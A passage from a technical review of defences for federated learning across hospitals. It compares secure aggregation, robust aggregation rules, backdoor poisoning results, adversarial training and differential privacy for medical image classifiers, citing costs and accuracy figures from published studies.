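| 3 | 3 | −310 − 850 | 843 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 2,009, which wraps to 9 |

The server learns only that the updates add up to 9. If hospital 3 replaces its 3 with −100, it sends 740 instead of 843, and both numbers look random. The sum wraps to 906, which stands for −94, and the average update falls from +0.03 to −0.31. The median would have moved only from +0.03 to +0.02, but the server can't compute it without the individual values.

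Real protocols must also handle a hospital losing its connection, because its partners' masks then fail to cancel. Each hospital therefore gives the others, in advance, shares of the secret from which it generates its masks. In Shamir's secret sharing, a hospital might hide the number 4 as the height at x = 0 of a random line, 4 + 7x, and hand out the heights 11, 18 and 25 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share is consistent with every possible secret. With enough shares, the server can rebuild the missing masks. Each hospital also adds a private mask, which protects its update if it arrives after the server has rebuilt its other masks.

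### What the sum still gives away

Every hospital can work out the sum of the updates, because the next shared model is the old one plus the average update. In the example, hospitals 1 and 3 can together subtract their own values from 9 to find hospital 2's update. With five hospitals, four would have to collude to find the fifth's update, while with only two, each can find the other's without colluding. No aggregation protocol can prevent this, because the hospitals use only the official result and their own updates.

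An outsider may also learn something from the sum. Ghodsi and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from sums over different numbers of participants, using a small network and small batches to make the attack easier. They couldn't make out anything in the reconstructions once a sum covered more than four participants. A federation of five hospitals is just past that point, and any one of them can subtract its own update to get a sum of four. This was one attack on one small network, so it doesn't establish a safe minimum number of participants, but it suggests that secure aggregation protects a small federation much less than a large one.

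### Why hidden numbers are hard to compare

Adding hidden numbers is easy because the masks cancel, but comparing them is much harder, as Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. A program that compares hidden numbers has to go through every digit. An ordinary program can stop at the first difference, but here the stopping point would reveal something about the numbers. A median takes several comparisons for each parameter, so a network with a million parameters needs millions of comparisons in every round.

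### Proofs that an update obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof lets a hospital convince the server that its hidden update satisfies some condition without revealing the update. Designers tend to keep the condition simple to limit the participants' work, as *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out. The condition in zPROBE is that each parameter of the update lies close to a median, which the server obtains without seeing individual updates:

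1. The server divides the participants into random groups and uses secure aggregation to learn each group's average.
2. It takes the median of these averages and announces how far from it an update may lie.
3. Each participant proves that its update is within that distance. The protocol has already tied it to one update, so it cannot switch to another after hearing the limit.
4. Those that pass take part in a final secure aggregation.

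The hospitals have to trust the server to follow these steps. With 50 participants and a neural network of 273,000 parameters, each participant needed 0.46 seconds of computing and 2.1 MB of traffic per round. The computing time was about twice that of secure aggregation alone.

This overhead is low because the server checks only a random sample of parameters. If an attacker has altered 30% of them, 15 checks have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker has altered only 1%, that chance falls to 14%, and raising it to 99.5% takes about 530 checks. For this reason, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *ByzSFL* that small changes to a few parameters could go undetected.

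zPROBE also needs more participants than most hospital federations have. Five hospitals can form at most two groups of two or more. The median of two averages is their midpoint, which one malicious hospital can move as far as it likes. Groups of two or three are also small enough for the image reconstruction that Ghodsi and colleagues demonstrated.

ByzSFL avoids groups by comparing each update with a trusted one. One of its two servers holds a small, clean dataset and computes a reference update from it. Each hospital then calculates its own weight in the average, following an earlier method called FLTrust:

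$$\text{weight}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g^*\cdot g_i}{\lVert g^*\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)$$

Here $g^*$ is the reference and $g_i$ is the hospital's update. The fraction is 1 if they point in the same direction and negative if they point in opposing directions. If the reference is (3, 4), an update of (4, 3) gets a weight of 0.96, and its reverse, (-4, -3), gets zero. The hospital also rescales its update to the length of the reference, so it gains nothing by sending a huge update. It encrypts the result and attaches a proof that it did the calculation correctly. One server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates, and the other decrypts only the sum. If the two servers collude, they can decrypt every update.

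Each hospital needs to know the reference to compute its weight, so an attacker can start with the reference and add a harmful change at right angles to it. In the example, adding (−2, 1.5) to the reference gives (1, 5.5), which still earns a weight of 0.89. An honest hospital may also get a low weight if its patients differ from those in the clean dataset. This could happen to a hospital with many children or bedridden patients if the dataset contains mostly adults who could stand for their X-rays.

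Encryption takes up most of ByzSFL's time. With two participants and 304,000 parameters, a round took 166 seconds, of which the proof took 8 and its verification less than 1. Each participant uploaded 128 MB. At 19,000 parameters, Fan and colleagues compared ByzSFL, at 38 seconds a round, with a version that did all the calculations on encrypted data, which took 3,224 seconds. (Another of their tables gives 13 seconds for ByzSFL at that size.)

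These proofs check the hospitals, but the server can also cheat, for example by unfairly excluding a hospital. Lesaignoux and colleagues make the server prove that it applied the filter correctly and averaged the updates that passed. Anyone can check the proof without learning the updates or which hospitals the filter rejected. The server still sees every update. Lesaignoux and colleagues left out privacy from the server because they considered all three problems too much for one paper. Their protocol would suit hospitals that trust a coordinator with their updates but want to audit its work.

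### Why a length limit stops only crude poisoning

The most common condition in these proofs is a limit on the length of the update, called a norm bound. It stops an attacker from multiplying an update by 100 to outweigh everyone else. It does not restrict the update's direction, so an attacker can still send an update of normal length in a harmful direction. If one of five equally weighted hospitals does this in the same direction for 500 rounds, its contributions add up to 100 times the length of a single update. The honest hospitals' updates may never reverse this change if it doesn't increase the model's error on their own images.

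An attacker can use this to install a backdoor, which makes the model misread any image that contains a chosen mark but leaves it accurate on all others. In *PriRoAgg*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested length limits against both kinds of attack, with ten participants training on small pictures of clothing. When attackers enlarged their updates, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 10%, no better than guessing, and a length limit restored it to 93.3%. The same limit did nothing against a backdoor. The model misread every marked picture but classified 93.1% of ordinary ones correctly, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the attack. On a harder set of colour photographs, with 40 participants, the limit reduced another backdoor's success rate from 62% to 39%.

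Even with a better rule, a proof covers only the calculation. A hospital that trains correctly on deliberately mislabelled scans can still truthfully prove that it followed every step.

### Splitting the computation among hospitals

Hou and colleagues argue that stronger defences have to use information about all the updates together. In PriRoAgg, each hospital splits its update into secret shares for the others, which jointly check the update and add up the shares they hold. The server can reconstruct only agreed totals. In one version, the hospitals vote on whether to raise or lower each parameter. If five hospitals' updates to a parameter are +0.04, +0.02, +0.03, −0.01 and +0.02, the server learns that four voted to raise it and one to lower it, but not which hospital voted to lower it. If the vote is too close, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the sum of the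 updates. Compared with no defence, this rule cut the backdoor's success rate from 94% to 0% on the clothing pictures, and from 62% to 13% on the photographs.

The hospitals must trust the server to follow the protocol, but the protocol allows for the server secretly pooling what it learns with a limited number of them (three out of ten in the clothing tests). The main weakness for medicine is that Hou and colleagues gave all participants similar data. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, it may be the only one to adjust the parameters that recognise that disease, and voting cannot distinguish this adjustment from a backdoor.

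*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) presents a protocol for participants whose data differ. Before applying Krum, it averages each update with its nearest neighbours, which makes honest updates look more alike. The participants compute the distances between updates from secret shares. The server learns those distances but not the updates, so it could tell which hospitals' updates resemble each other. The protocol works if the number of participants exceeds both $3b$ and $2(z+b)$, where $b$ of them are malicious and $z$ pool their information to spy on the rest. Five hospitals can thus tolerate one malicious participant and one spy, provided that none of the five colludes with the server.

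*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses small committees of participants instead of a server, and they find the median by counting. For the five updates above, they might start with the range from −0.08 to +0.08 and count how many values are at most 0. Only one is, so the median must be higher. All five values are at most 0.04, and three are at most 0.02, so the committees keep halving the range until they reach +0.02. They add noise to every count for differential privacy. The protocol requires that fewer than a quarter of the participants be malicious.

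Touat and colleagues built Giskard for 10,000 participants or more, and it makes little sense for five. By their formula, hiding one participant's contribution to the median of a single parameter, with an epsilon of 1 and ten counts, requires noise with a standard deviation of about 15 in each count, but with five hospitals no count can exceed 5. The median also fails when participants' data differ strongly. In a test without privacy noise, with 25 attackers among 100 participants, a model trained using the median classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly when all participants had similar data, but only 18% when about half of them had mostly one digit. With CAF, the model still classified 97% correctly in the second case, but Touat and colleagues consider CAF too demanding to run on hidden updates.

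### Several servers, encrypted updates and trusted hardware

Hospitals can also divide their trust between two servers. In ELSA, which Rathee, Shen and colleagues published in 2023, two servers jointly check that each hospital's update is within a length limit, and neither can see the update unless they collude. Hospitals could ask two independent institutions, such as a university and a health authority, to run the servers.

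*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) supports more elaborate rules, including Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Two or more servers each hold part of the decryption key, so one honest server can block an improper decryption. To compare 4 and 2, the servers multiply the encrypted difference by a secret random number, say 37, and decrypt the result. The result, 74, is positive, so the first value is larger. The servers can then sort the values with ordinary arithmetic, which is far faster than sorting encrypted numbers.

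The published design seems to reveal more than Kasyap and colleagues intend. The same multiplier applies to every parameter in a round, so the servers learn the whole pattern of differences between two hospitals' updates except its scale. More seriously, each hospital publishes $g^u$ for every parameter value $u$, where $g$ is a public number, so that the servers can check each other's arithmetic. Kasyap and colleagues rely on $u$ being hard to recover from $g^u$. That is true if $u$ is a huge random number, but a parameter value rounded to 20 bits has only about a million possibilities, so anyone could calculate $g^u$ for all of them and look up the match. Lesaignoux and colleagues avoid this by mixing a fresh random number into each published value. PRoVeFL needs a similar fix before hospitals could rely on it for privacy.

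Trusted hardware removes the need to compute on hidden numbers. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read. Hospitals could send encrypted updates to the enclave, which would decrypt them and run any filter, including CAF, at close to ordinary speed. The hospitals would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and rely on nobody breaking into the enclave. Fan and colleagues say enclaves offer strong security, but warn that needing particular hardware limits where they can be used.

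### Costs at hospital scale

| System and rule | Source of figures | Participants | Parameters | Computing time per round | Traffic per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zPROBE, distance from median | Ghodsi and colleagues | 50 | 273,000 | 0.46 s per participant | 2.1 MB per participant |
| ByzSFL, FLTrust | Fan and colleagues | 2 | 304,000 | 166 s in total | 128 MB upload per participant |
| ELSA, limit on each parameter | Kasyap and colleagues | 50 | 500,000 | 17.5 s per participant, 11.2 s per server | 258 MB per participant, 3.2 GB per server |
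| PRoVeFL, limit on each parameter | Kasyap and colleagues | 50 | 500,000 | 0.7 s per participant, 1.0 s per server | 20 MB per participant, 10 MB per server |
| PRoVeFL, trimmed mean | Kasyap and colleagues | 10 | 100,000 | Graph only | 61 MB between servers |
| Giskard, median | Touat and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | Graph only | 392 GB per participant (calculated) |

The systems in the table enforce different rules and ran on different computers, so the table is not a ranking. The figures for ELSA come from the designers of a competing system. Hou and colleagues published PriRoAgg's running times only as graphs, for ten participants, which is a realistic number of hospitals, and by default for a tiny model of 1,000 parameters.

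None of these tests used clinical images, and the largest model that Kasyap and colleagues timed had 818,000 parameters, compared with 25.6 million in ResNet-50. If ByzSFL's running time and upload size keep growing in proportion to the model, a round with ResNet-50 would take nearly four hours and each hospital would upload about 11 GB. The upload is manageable because it would take a minute and a half at one gigabit per second. Four hours a round is a problem when training takes hundreds of rounds, although hospitals could shorten each round by spreading the encryption over many processors.

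The hospitals could also train less of the network together. If they start from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and adjust only its last layer, a classifier for 14 findings has about 29,000 parameters to protect. Based on Fan and colleagues' figures, a round of ByzSFL would then take about a minute or less. But the hospitals could no longer adapt the earlier layers, which pick out image features, to X-rays.

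## Experiments on adversarial training across separate hospitals

Secure and robust aggregation do not protect against images altered after deployment. Each hospital can address these by doing adversarial training on its own records. This works less well than adversarial training on pooled data, even without privacy noise, which causes further losses. Most of the evidence comes from datasets of small images that researchers divide among simulated participants.

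### Benchmarks from 2020 to 2023

Zizzo and colleagues ran the first such experiments in 2020. They divided each of three picture collections into 51 equal shares, and every participant trained in every round on batches that were half clean and half altered. They then compared the results with the same training on pooled data:

| Pictures | Perturbation limit | PGD steps | Clean accuracy, pooled → federated | Robust accuracy, pooled → federated |
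|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 40 | 99.15% → 99.09% | 92.76% → 90.92% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.15 | 15 | 89.33% → 88.67% | 80.35% → 69.41% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 10 | 75.20% → 70.29% | 38.58% → 35.59% |

On the clothing images, robust accuracy fell by 11 points while clean accuracy hardly changed, so a federation that monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the drop.

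Training was much harder on handwriting from 3,500 people, three of whom took part in each round. It failed to converge when half or all of each batch was altered, and worked only when Zizzo and colleagues started with 10% altered images and switched to 80% after 200 rounds. Robust accuracy then reached 33.7%, compared with 37.2% for pooled training, but clean accuracy was ten points lower than with pooled data. The 33.7% is probably too high, because the robust accuracy of all their handwriting models dropped by 10–20% when they searched harder for harmful alterations, using 100 PGD steps from 40 random starting points. They could not explain the drop. Hospitals would also struggle to find such a schedule, because tuning it takes many trial runs on data they cannot pool.

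Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*, had each participant alter its share of a public dataset to fool its own current model and send the altered images to the others, so no private record left its site. With five participants and colour photographs, the exchange raised accuracy on altered images from 62% to 71% when the participants had similar data, and from 65% to 71% when their data differed sharply. But Luo and colleagues tested only attacks prepared on a different model, which are weaker than attacks by someone who has the shared model itself, as every participating hospital does.

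*Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports far more damage from differences between participants. The researchers divided colour photographs of ten kinds of object among 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. Going from similar to heterogeneous data lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary training from 78.8% to 61.1%. With adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 58.8% to 15.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and robust accuracy halved from 26.1% to 13.0%. In another set of runs, clean accuracy under adversarial training fell only from 58.0% to 46.8%. The size of the loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the experimental set-up, including how researchers divide the pictures, so the worst figure does not predict the loss in hospitals.

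### Why adversarial training pulls hospitals apart

During local training, each hospital's copy of the model drifts towards fitting that hospital's own patients. PGD computes its alterations from the gradient of that copy, so each copy learns to resist the alterations that would fool it, which differ from those that would fool other hospitals' copies.

Differences in how common a disease is make the problem worse, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a classifier looks for pleural effusion using a single score. The scores of patients with an effusion are spread around +1 and those of patients without one around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker can move any score by up to $r$, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is

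$$t=\frac{1}{2(1-r)}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of images with an effusion. CheXpert's share is 41.3%, so its best threshold without an attacker is 0.18. In the Vietnamese collection, where the share is 4.1%, it is 1.58. If the attacker can move scores by 0.5, the thresholds become 0.35 and 3.15, and the gap between the two hospitals doubles from 1.4 to 2.8. Altered images of the two kinds are harder to tell apart, so each classifier relies more on which diagnosis is common locally. An average of the two thresholds suits neither hospital.

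Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, measured this drift in real networks as the distance between each participant's parameters and the average. The drift grew as they strengthened the attacks used in training. They also saw robust accuracy deteriorate late in federated training, compared with pooled training. They present the drift as the likely but unproven cause, and Zhang and colleagues likewise call their own account of diverging decision boundaries a conjecture.

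Differences in hospitals' mixes of diagnoses do not necessarily stop an image altered at one hospital from fooling another's model. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much the harm can differ between two participants' local models. The limit rises as their mixes of diagnoses diverge, but a high limit doesn't guarantee that an image that fools one model will fail to fool the other. The result also doesn't help hospitals that all use the same final model, because an attacker at one of them already has the model that the others use.

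### Re-weighting and regularisation

Zhu and colleagues' remedy changes the server's average. Each participant reports its loss on altered images, and the server multiplies that loss by the participant's share of the data. The server then gives more weight to the participants with the lowest products, typically 1.2 times as much. With five equal hospitals and one favoured, the favoured hospital would count for 23% of the average and the others for 19% each. On heterogeneous colour photographs, the method raised clean accuracy from 58.1% to 63.4% and robust accuracy from 32.6% to 37.1%. Against AutoAttack, a tougher combination of attacks, robust accuracy rose less, from 29.2% to 31.7%.

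The method gives less influence to hospitals whose patients the model handles badly. Zhu and colleagues tried favouring participants with high losses instead, and it made the model worse. They also found that the favoured participant changed from round to round. That would probably not happen among the five X-ray collections, because their sizes differ so much. The Vietnamese collection would rank lowest and receive the extra weight in every round unless its loss were nearly six times that of ChestX-ray14, and the extra weight would only raise its share from 3.1% to 3.7%.

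Zhang and colleagues left the server's average alone and changed the training at each site. For each image $i$, they count the number of PGD steps, $d_i$, needed to make the local model get it wrong. Images that take few steps lie close to the decision boundary and get more weight:

$$\rho_i=1-\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

Three images that take 1, 3 and 6 steps get weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The loss for an image $x$ with altered version $x'$ and label $y$ is then

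$$\rho_i\,\ell(w;x',y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x')\,\|\,f_{\mathrm{global}}(x)\big)$$

The second term, the regularisation, penalises a local model when its predictions on the altered image differ from the shared model's predictions on the original. KL measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because every hospital compares its model with the same shared model, the penalty limits how far the local models drift apart.

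In the test where ordinary adversarial training had collapsed to 15.3%, this method reached 52.2% clean and 27.0% robust accuracy. But TRADES, an earlier form of adversarial training that compares a model's outputs on altered and original images, achieved much of the same gain, with 46.3% clean and 22.1% robust accuracy.

The large effect of the re-weighting is also puzzling. Removing it lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points, while removing the regularisation lowered it by 1.1. Yet in a batch of 64 images, half needing one step and half needing ten, the formula gives almost equal weights of 0.997 and 0.972. Either the results are very sensitive to small differences in weight, or the code scales the weights in a way not shown in the printed formula.

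### The cost in computing

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Each PGD step also takes one of each. If a hospital alters a share $p$ of each batch using $k$ PGD steps, its work per batch, compared with ordinary training, is

$$1+pk$$

Training with ten PGD steps takes 11 times as much computation as ordinary training if every image is altered, and six times as much if only half are. Zizzo and colleagues used 40 steps on half the digits, which took 21 times as much computation as ordinary training. Good software can reduce these figures somewhat, because PGD needs the gradient only for the image and can skip computing the gradient for the parameters.

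The other hospitals have to wait for the largest one to finish training. On a computer that trains on 200 images a second, one ordinary pass through the largest hospital's 170,153 MIMIC-CXR images takes 14 minutes. With ten PGD steps per image, it takes 2.6 hours. The Vietnamese hospital finishes its own pass with PGD in 14 minutes, then waits. Adversarial training doesn't change the amount of data that the hospitals send.

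The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters images in a single step, would only double the work, but Luo and colleagues warn that models trained this way can remain vulnerable to attacks that take several steps. Xiong and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only effective defence against altered inputs, despite the extra work it requires, but note that it works only against the kinds of attack used in training.

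### A malicious hospital can remove the protection unnoticed

Most methods of federated adversarial training assume honest participants, according to *Lorica* (2025). Zizzo and colleagues tested it with malicious participants, using the robust aggregation rules described earlier. They made as many of the 51 participants malicious as each rule is designed to tolerate: 24 for the trimmed mean and Krum, and 12 for Bulyan.

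The attackers targeted the trimmed mean with updates about one and a half standard deviations from the average, close enough to pass as updates from honest participants. Clean accuracy on the digits stayed at 94%, but robust accuracy fell from 93% to 46% at best, and then kept falling. Robust accuracy was higher with Bulyan, at 79%.

Krum selects a single participant's update, which allowed a more deceptive attack. The attackers submitted a model with misleading gradients, so PGD could no longer find the harmful alterations. The model's robust accuracy measured 82% in the standard PGD test, but only 0.3% against an attack that corrected for the misleading gradients. Hospitals should test a finished model with several kinds of attack, including some that don't use its gradients.

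### Heartbeats and brain signals

Çelik and Güllü (2025), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on ECG Classification in Federated Learning via Adversarial Training*, applied adversarial training to ECG recordings. They cut recordings of 47 patients into 109,468 half-second pieces, each centred on one heartbeat, and trained a small network to sort them into five types. They set aside 20% for testing and divided the rest among ten simulated participants. Each participant trained on its original pieces and on copies altered by PGD, with the alterations limited to 8/255 of each piece's range.

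| Test data | Accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training | Recall, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.4% → 97.6% | 92.8% → 88.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 35.1% → 94.8% | 21.3% → 80.1% |
| FGSM, one step | 73.9% → 95.4% | 47.3% → 81.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.5% → 46.7% | 2.4% → 26.8% |

Accuracy on unaltered heartbeats fell by less than a point, but recall fell by four points. Recall here appears to be the share of each type of heartbeat that the model recognised, averaged over the five types. Most heartbeats in the database are normal, so the gap suggests that recognition worsened mainly for the rarer, abnormal types. Training against changes within a fixed size limit gave much weaker protection against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error but sets no fixed limit on its size.

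These results probably overstate the method's performance. Çelik and Güllü seem to have split the data by heartbeat rather than by patient, so the training set probably included other heartbeats from each test patient. The data for all ten participants also came from one database, with none of the differences in equipment and patients found between real hospitals. The study did not measure privacy, although adversarially trained models can leak more about their training records than ordinary ones.

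*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) used a federation whose participants had real differences between them. Each participant was one person whose brain signals a computer had to interpret, for example to tell which movement the person was imagining. The five datasets had 8 to 14 people each, and each model was tested on a person who had taken no part in its training.

On the dataset with six imagined movements, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 38.9% to 29.3% with pooled data and from 35.5% to 25.9% in a federation, a loss of 9.6 points in both cases. Federation clearly increased the loss in only one of the five datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the pooled version used single-step alterations and the federated one used PGD. Still, these results contrast with the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that everyone within a dataset performed each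 task equally often, so participants differed only in their signals, whereas hospitals also differ in their mix of labels.

Jia and colleagues then recovered the lost accuracy by letting each participant keep its own settings for the network's batch normalisation layers during training, while the server averaged everything else. These layers rescale the network's internal values using the mean and spread of the current batch. With single-step adversarial training on the six movements, this change raised clean accuracy from 26.1% to 40.7% and robust accuracy from 20.3% to 25.0%. Also disturbing the parameters slightly during training raised these to 41.9% and 27.8%.

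A hospital could adopt the same layers. Jia and colleagues' finished model processes eight recordings from the same person at a time and normalises them together, but if a hospital did this with X-rays from different patients, one patient's result would depend slightly on the other patients' images in the batch.

### Vision–language models and their frozen encoders

Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, studied a newer kind of medical model in April 2026. They started from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and adapted it to three sets of medical images: CT scans of organs, slides of bowel tissue and microscope images of kidney cells. Five simulated hospitals, each with one dominant class of image, trained for 50 rounds. The study used no adversarial training. Instead, it tested two defences that act when the finished model reads an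 image:

- **Test-time counterattack (TTC)** adds a second small alteration to the image, chosen to move CLIP's internal description of it away from where the attacker put it. It makes each reading take about 1.2 times as long.
- **CLIPure** leaves the image alone and adjusts the internal description until it looks more like that of a clean image. It takes about 1.8 times as long.

The attacks had weak, medium and strong settings, with limits of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 per pixel. For federated averaging, the accuracy under PGD was:

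| Images | No attack | Attack | No defence | TTC | CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | 90.1% | Weak | 77.0% | 21.0% | 73.8% |
| | | Strong | 49.1% | 16.2% | 53.2% |
| Bowel tissue | 84.7% | Weak | 37.8% | 31.3% | 39.0% |
| | | Strong | 12.4% | 22.7% | 19.2% |
| Kidney cells | 59.0% | Weak | 3.7% | 32.1% | 3.7% |
| | | Strong | 0.0% | 32.1% | 0.0% |

Fime and colleagues conclude that both defences reduce the harm, but their results often contradict this. TTC lowered accuracy by 56 points on weakly altered organ scans. Its apparent success on kidney cells is doubtful because accuracy was exactly 32.07% under every attack at every strength, as it would be if the model gave the same answer for every image. CLIPure made little difference in most of these tests.

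Fime and colleagues treat an alteration as imperceptible if the altered image scores at least 0.85 on a standard measure of similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. At the highest limit on pixel changes, the scores were between 0.64 and 0.75, so the alterations were visible by this measure. At the lowest limit, the scores were at least 0.98, and these imperceptible alterations still cut accuracy on bowel tissue by more than half. Some attacks were milder than their stated limits allowed. In the medium setting, the basic iterative method, which repeats small steps from the original image, took ten steps of 0.001, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.01, a third of the stated limit.

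Fime and colleagues attribute much of the damage to alterations that spread from one hospital to the others when the server averages their updates. Their main experiment cannot show this, because they altered images only after training. They also did not compare their results with those of a model trained on pooled data. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison, using ordinary networks and colour photographs. Without adversarial training, both the pooled and the federated model misclassified every PGD-altered image.

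The weakness more likely comes from CLIP itself. In the main experiment, the hospitals froze the parameters of CLIP's image encoder and trained only the final classifying layer. Anyone can download the encoder and look for image alterations that confuse it, whether one hospital or five trained the last layer. The last layer still affected robustness. Under the weak PGD attack, accuracy on organ scans was 77.0% with federated averaging but only 5.6% with FedProx, a variant that keeps local models close to the shared one.

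When Fime and colleagues let the hospitals train the whole network on the organ scans, FedBN, in which each hospital keeps its own normalisation layers, overtook federated averaging. FedBN's accuracy under weak PGD rose from 2.8% to 96.4%, while federated averaging's fell to 5.2%. The attack changed few of federated averaging's correct predictions, which suggests that its training had failed and the model was already misclassifying clean images. FedBN's 96.4% is surprisingly high for a model with no adversarial training and needs confirming with stronger attacks.

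Training the whole network took 4.2 times as long as training only the last layer. Hospitals may also prefer to train only the last layer because it makes encrypted aggregation practical. If they do, they should first test the pretrained encoder against altered images, because adversarial training of the last layer cannot change the features the encoder extracts.

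## Experiments that combine differential privacy with adversarial training

A hospital can train on adversarially altered images and still give its patients the same differential privacy guarantee, with the same epsilon, as ordinary training would. However, adversarial training and differential privacy both lower accuracy. Most experiments that combine them use small images and pooled data. Two medical studies tested the combination with federated learning, one with two participants and the other with three.

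### Why one clip per record is still enough

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a length of at most $C$, and adversarial training changes only what happens before the clipping. The hospital takes record $i$, with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$, alters the image to fool the current model $w_t$, and computes the gradient on the altered image:

$$g_i=\nabla_w\,\ell\big(w_t;\,A(x_i,y_i,w_t),\,y_i\big)$$

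Here $A$ is PGD or another attack. Removing one record from the batch removes its gradient and leaves the others unchanged. The sum of the clipped gradients still changes by at most $C$, so the same noise gives the same epsilon. The altered image also depends on $w_t$, and therefore on other patients' records. But the hospital has already added noise to every step that led to $w_t$, and the accounting allows each step to depend on the results of earlier ones.

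Suppose the clipping threshold $C$ is 1, and a record's gradient is (0.6, 0.8) on the original image and (3, 4) on the altered one. The gradients have lengths 1 and 5, so clipping leaves the first unchanged and shortens the second to (0.6, 0.8). This preserves the privacy guarantee but removes four-fifths of the second gradient's length.

Bu, Li and Zhao combined differential privacy with adversarial training in DP-Adv, a 2021 algorithm that replaces every image in a batch with exactly one altered version. Phan and colleagues presented an older algorithm, StoBatch, in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019). StoBatch adds noise to the images and makes the altered versions from the noisy images. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis write in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) that StoBatch reduces accuracy and robustness,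 and that DP-Adv does better on both.

Thakkar and colleagues still doubt that DP-Adv's guarantee is complete, because one record produces many altered images over repeated passes through the data, and these might together reveal more than a single image would. The standard accounting already covers this, because it counts every step in which a record could take part toward the privacy budget, whether or not the image is the same each time.

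The argument does fail if one patient's record can affect another's gradient. Batch normalisation allows this because it normalises each image using statistics from the whole batch. In a batch of ten, removing one record could change the other nine gradients too. Each of those could reverse direction at length $C$, a change of $2C$, so the sum could move by $19C$ instead of $C$. For the X-ray experiments in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022) froze these layers at their pretrained values. In *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?*, Usynin, Klause and colleagues (2022) replaced them with group normalisation, which uses statistics from one image at a time. The re-weighting method of Zhang, Li and colleagues has the same flaw, since each image's weight depends on how many PGD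 steps the whole batch needed.

A hospital can also break the privacy guarantee by training on both an original image and its altered version if the software clips their gradients separately. One record can then move the gradient sum by $2C$ while the noise is scaled for only $C$, so the true epsilon is roughly twice the reported one. Adding the two losses for each record and clipping a single gradient fixes this. Making the altered images in advance is also risky if the hospital uses a model that it trained on the same patients without noise, because each altered image can then carry information about other patients.

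Combining DP-SGD with PGD adversarial training is less slow than it might seem, because the hospital has to compute DP-SGD's slow per-record gradients only once per batch. The PGD steps need gradients only with respect to the images, and ordinary software computes those separately for each image in one pass.

### Whether privacy noise makes a model easier to fool

Differential privacy's formal guarantee does not cover adversarial robustness. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same small network on handwritten digits with and without DP-SGD, using no adversarial training. The private network, with an epsilon below 5, classified 96.5% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary network. The gap was wider under a PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.1, where the private network's accuracy was 60.9% and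 the ordinary network's was 80.4%. The smallest alteration that would change the network's answer was also about 15% smaller on average for the private network.

Image changes that can happen by accident harmed the private network even more. When Tursynbek and colleagues brightened the digits, the private network classified 27.6% of them correctly, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary network. When they changed the contrast, the figures were 71.7% and 95.6%. Results on digits are a poor guide to results on X-rays, but hospitals should test for this weakness because their machines differ in exposure and contrast.

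In one result, however, private networks trained with a very large clipping threshold seemed to resist strong single-step attacks better than ordinary networks. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that this apparent robustness was probably an illusion. They trained two kinds of network on handwritten digits, using many combinations of noise and clipping. In some of the private networks, PGD's success rate levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%.

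They then tried the boundary attack, which does not use gradients. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping only the moves after which the model is still wrong. The networks that had seemed to resist PGD were the most vulnerable to this attack. Many of their gradients were exactly zero and the rest were extremely large, so they gave PGD little useful information. This effect, called gradient masking, also made the standard PGD test misleading in Zizzo and colleagues' experiment with Krum.

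The table shows how often the boundary attack succeeded with a small alteration. Boenisch and colleagues attacked only digits that the network had classified correctly, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the differences in success rate.

| Training | Noise σ | Clipping threshold $C$ | Attack success, custom network | Attack success, LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | None | 19.1% | 27.5% |
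| Private | 1.3 | 1 | 21.6% | 38.5% |
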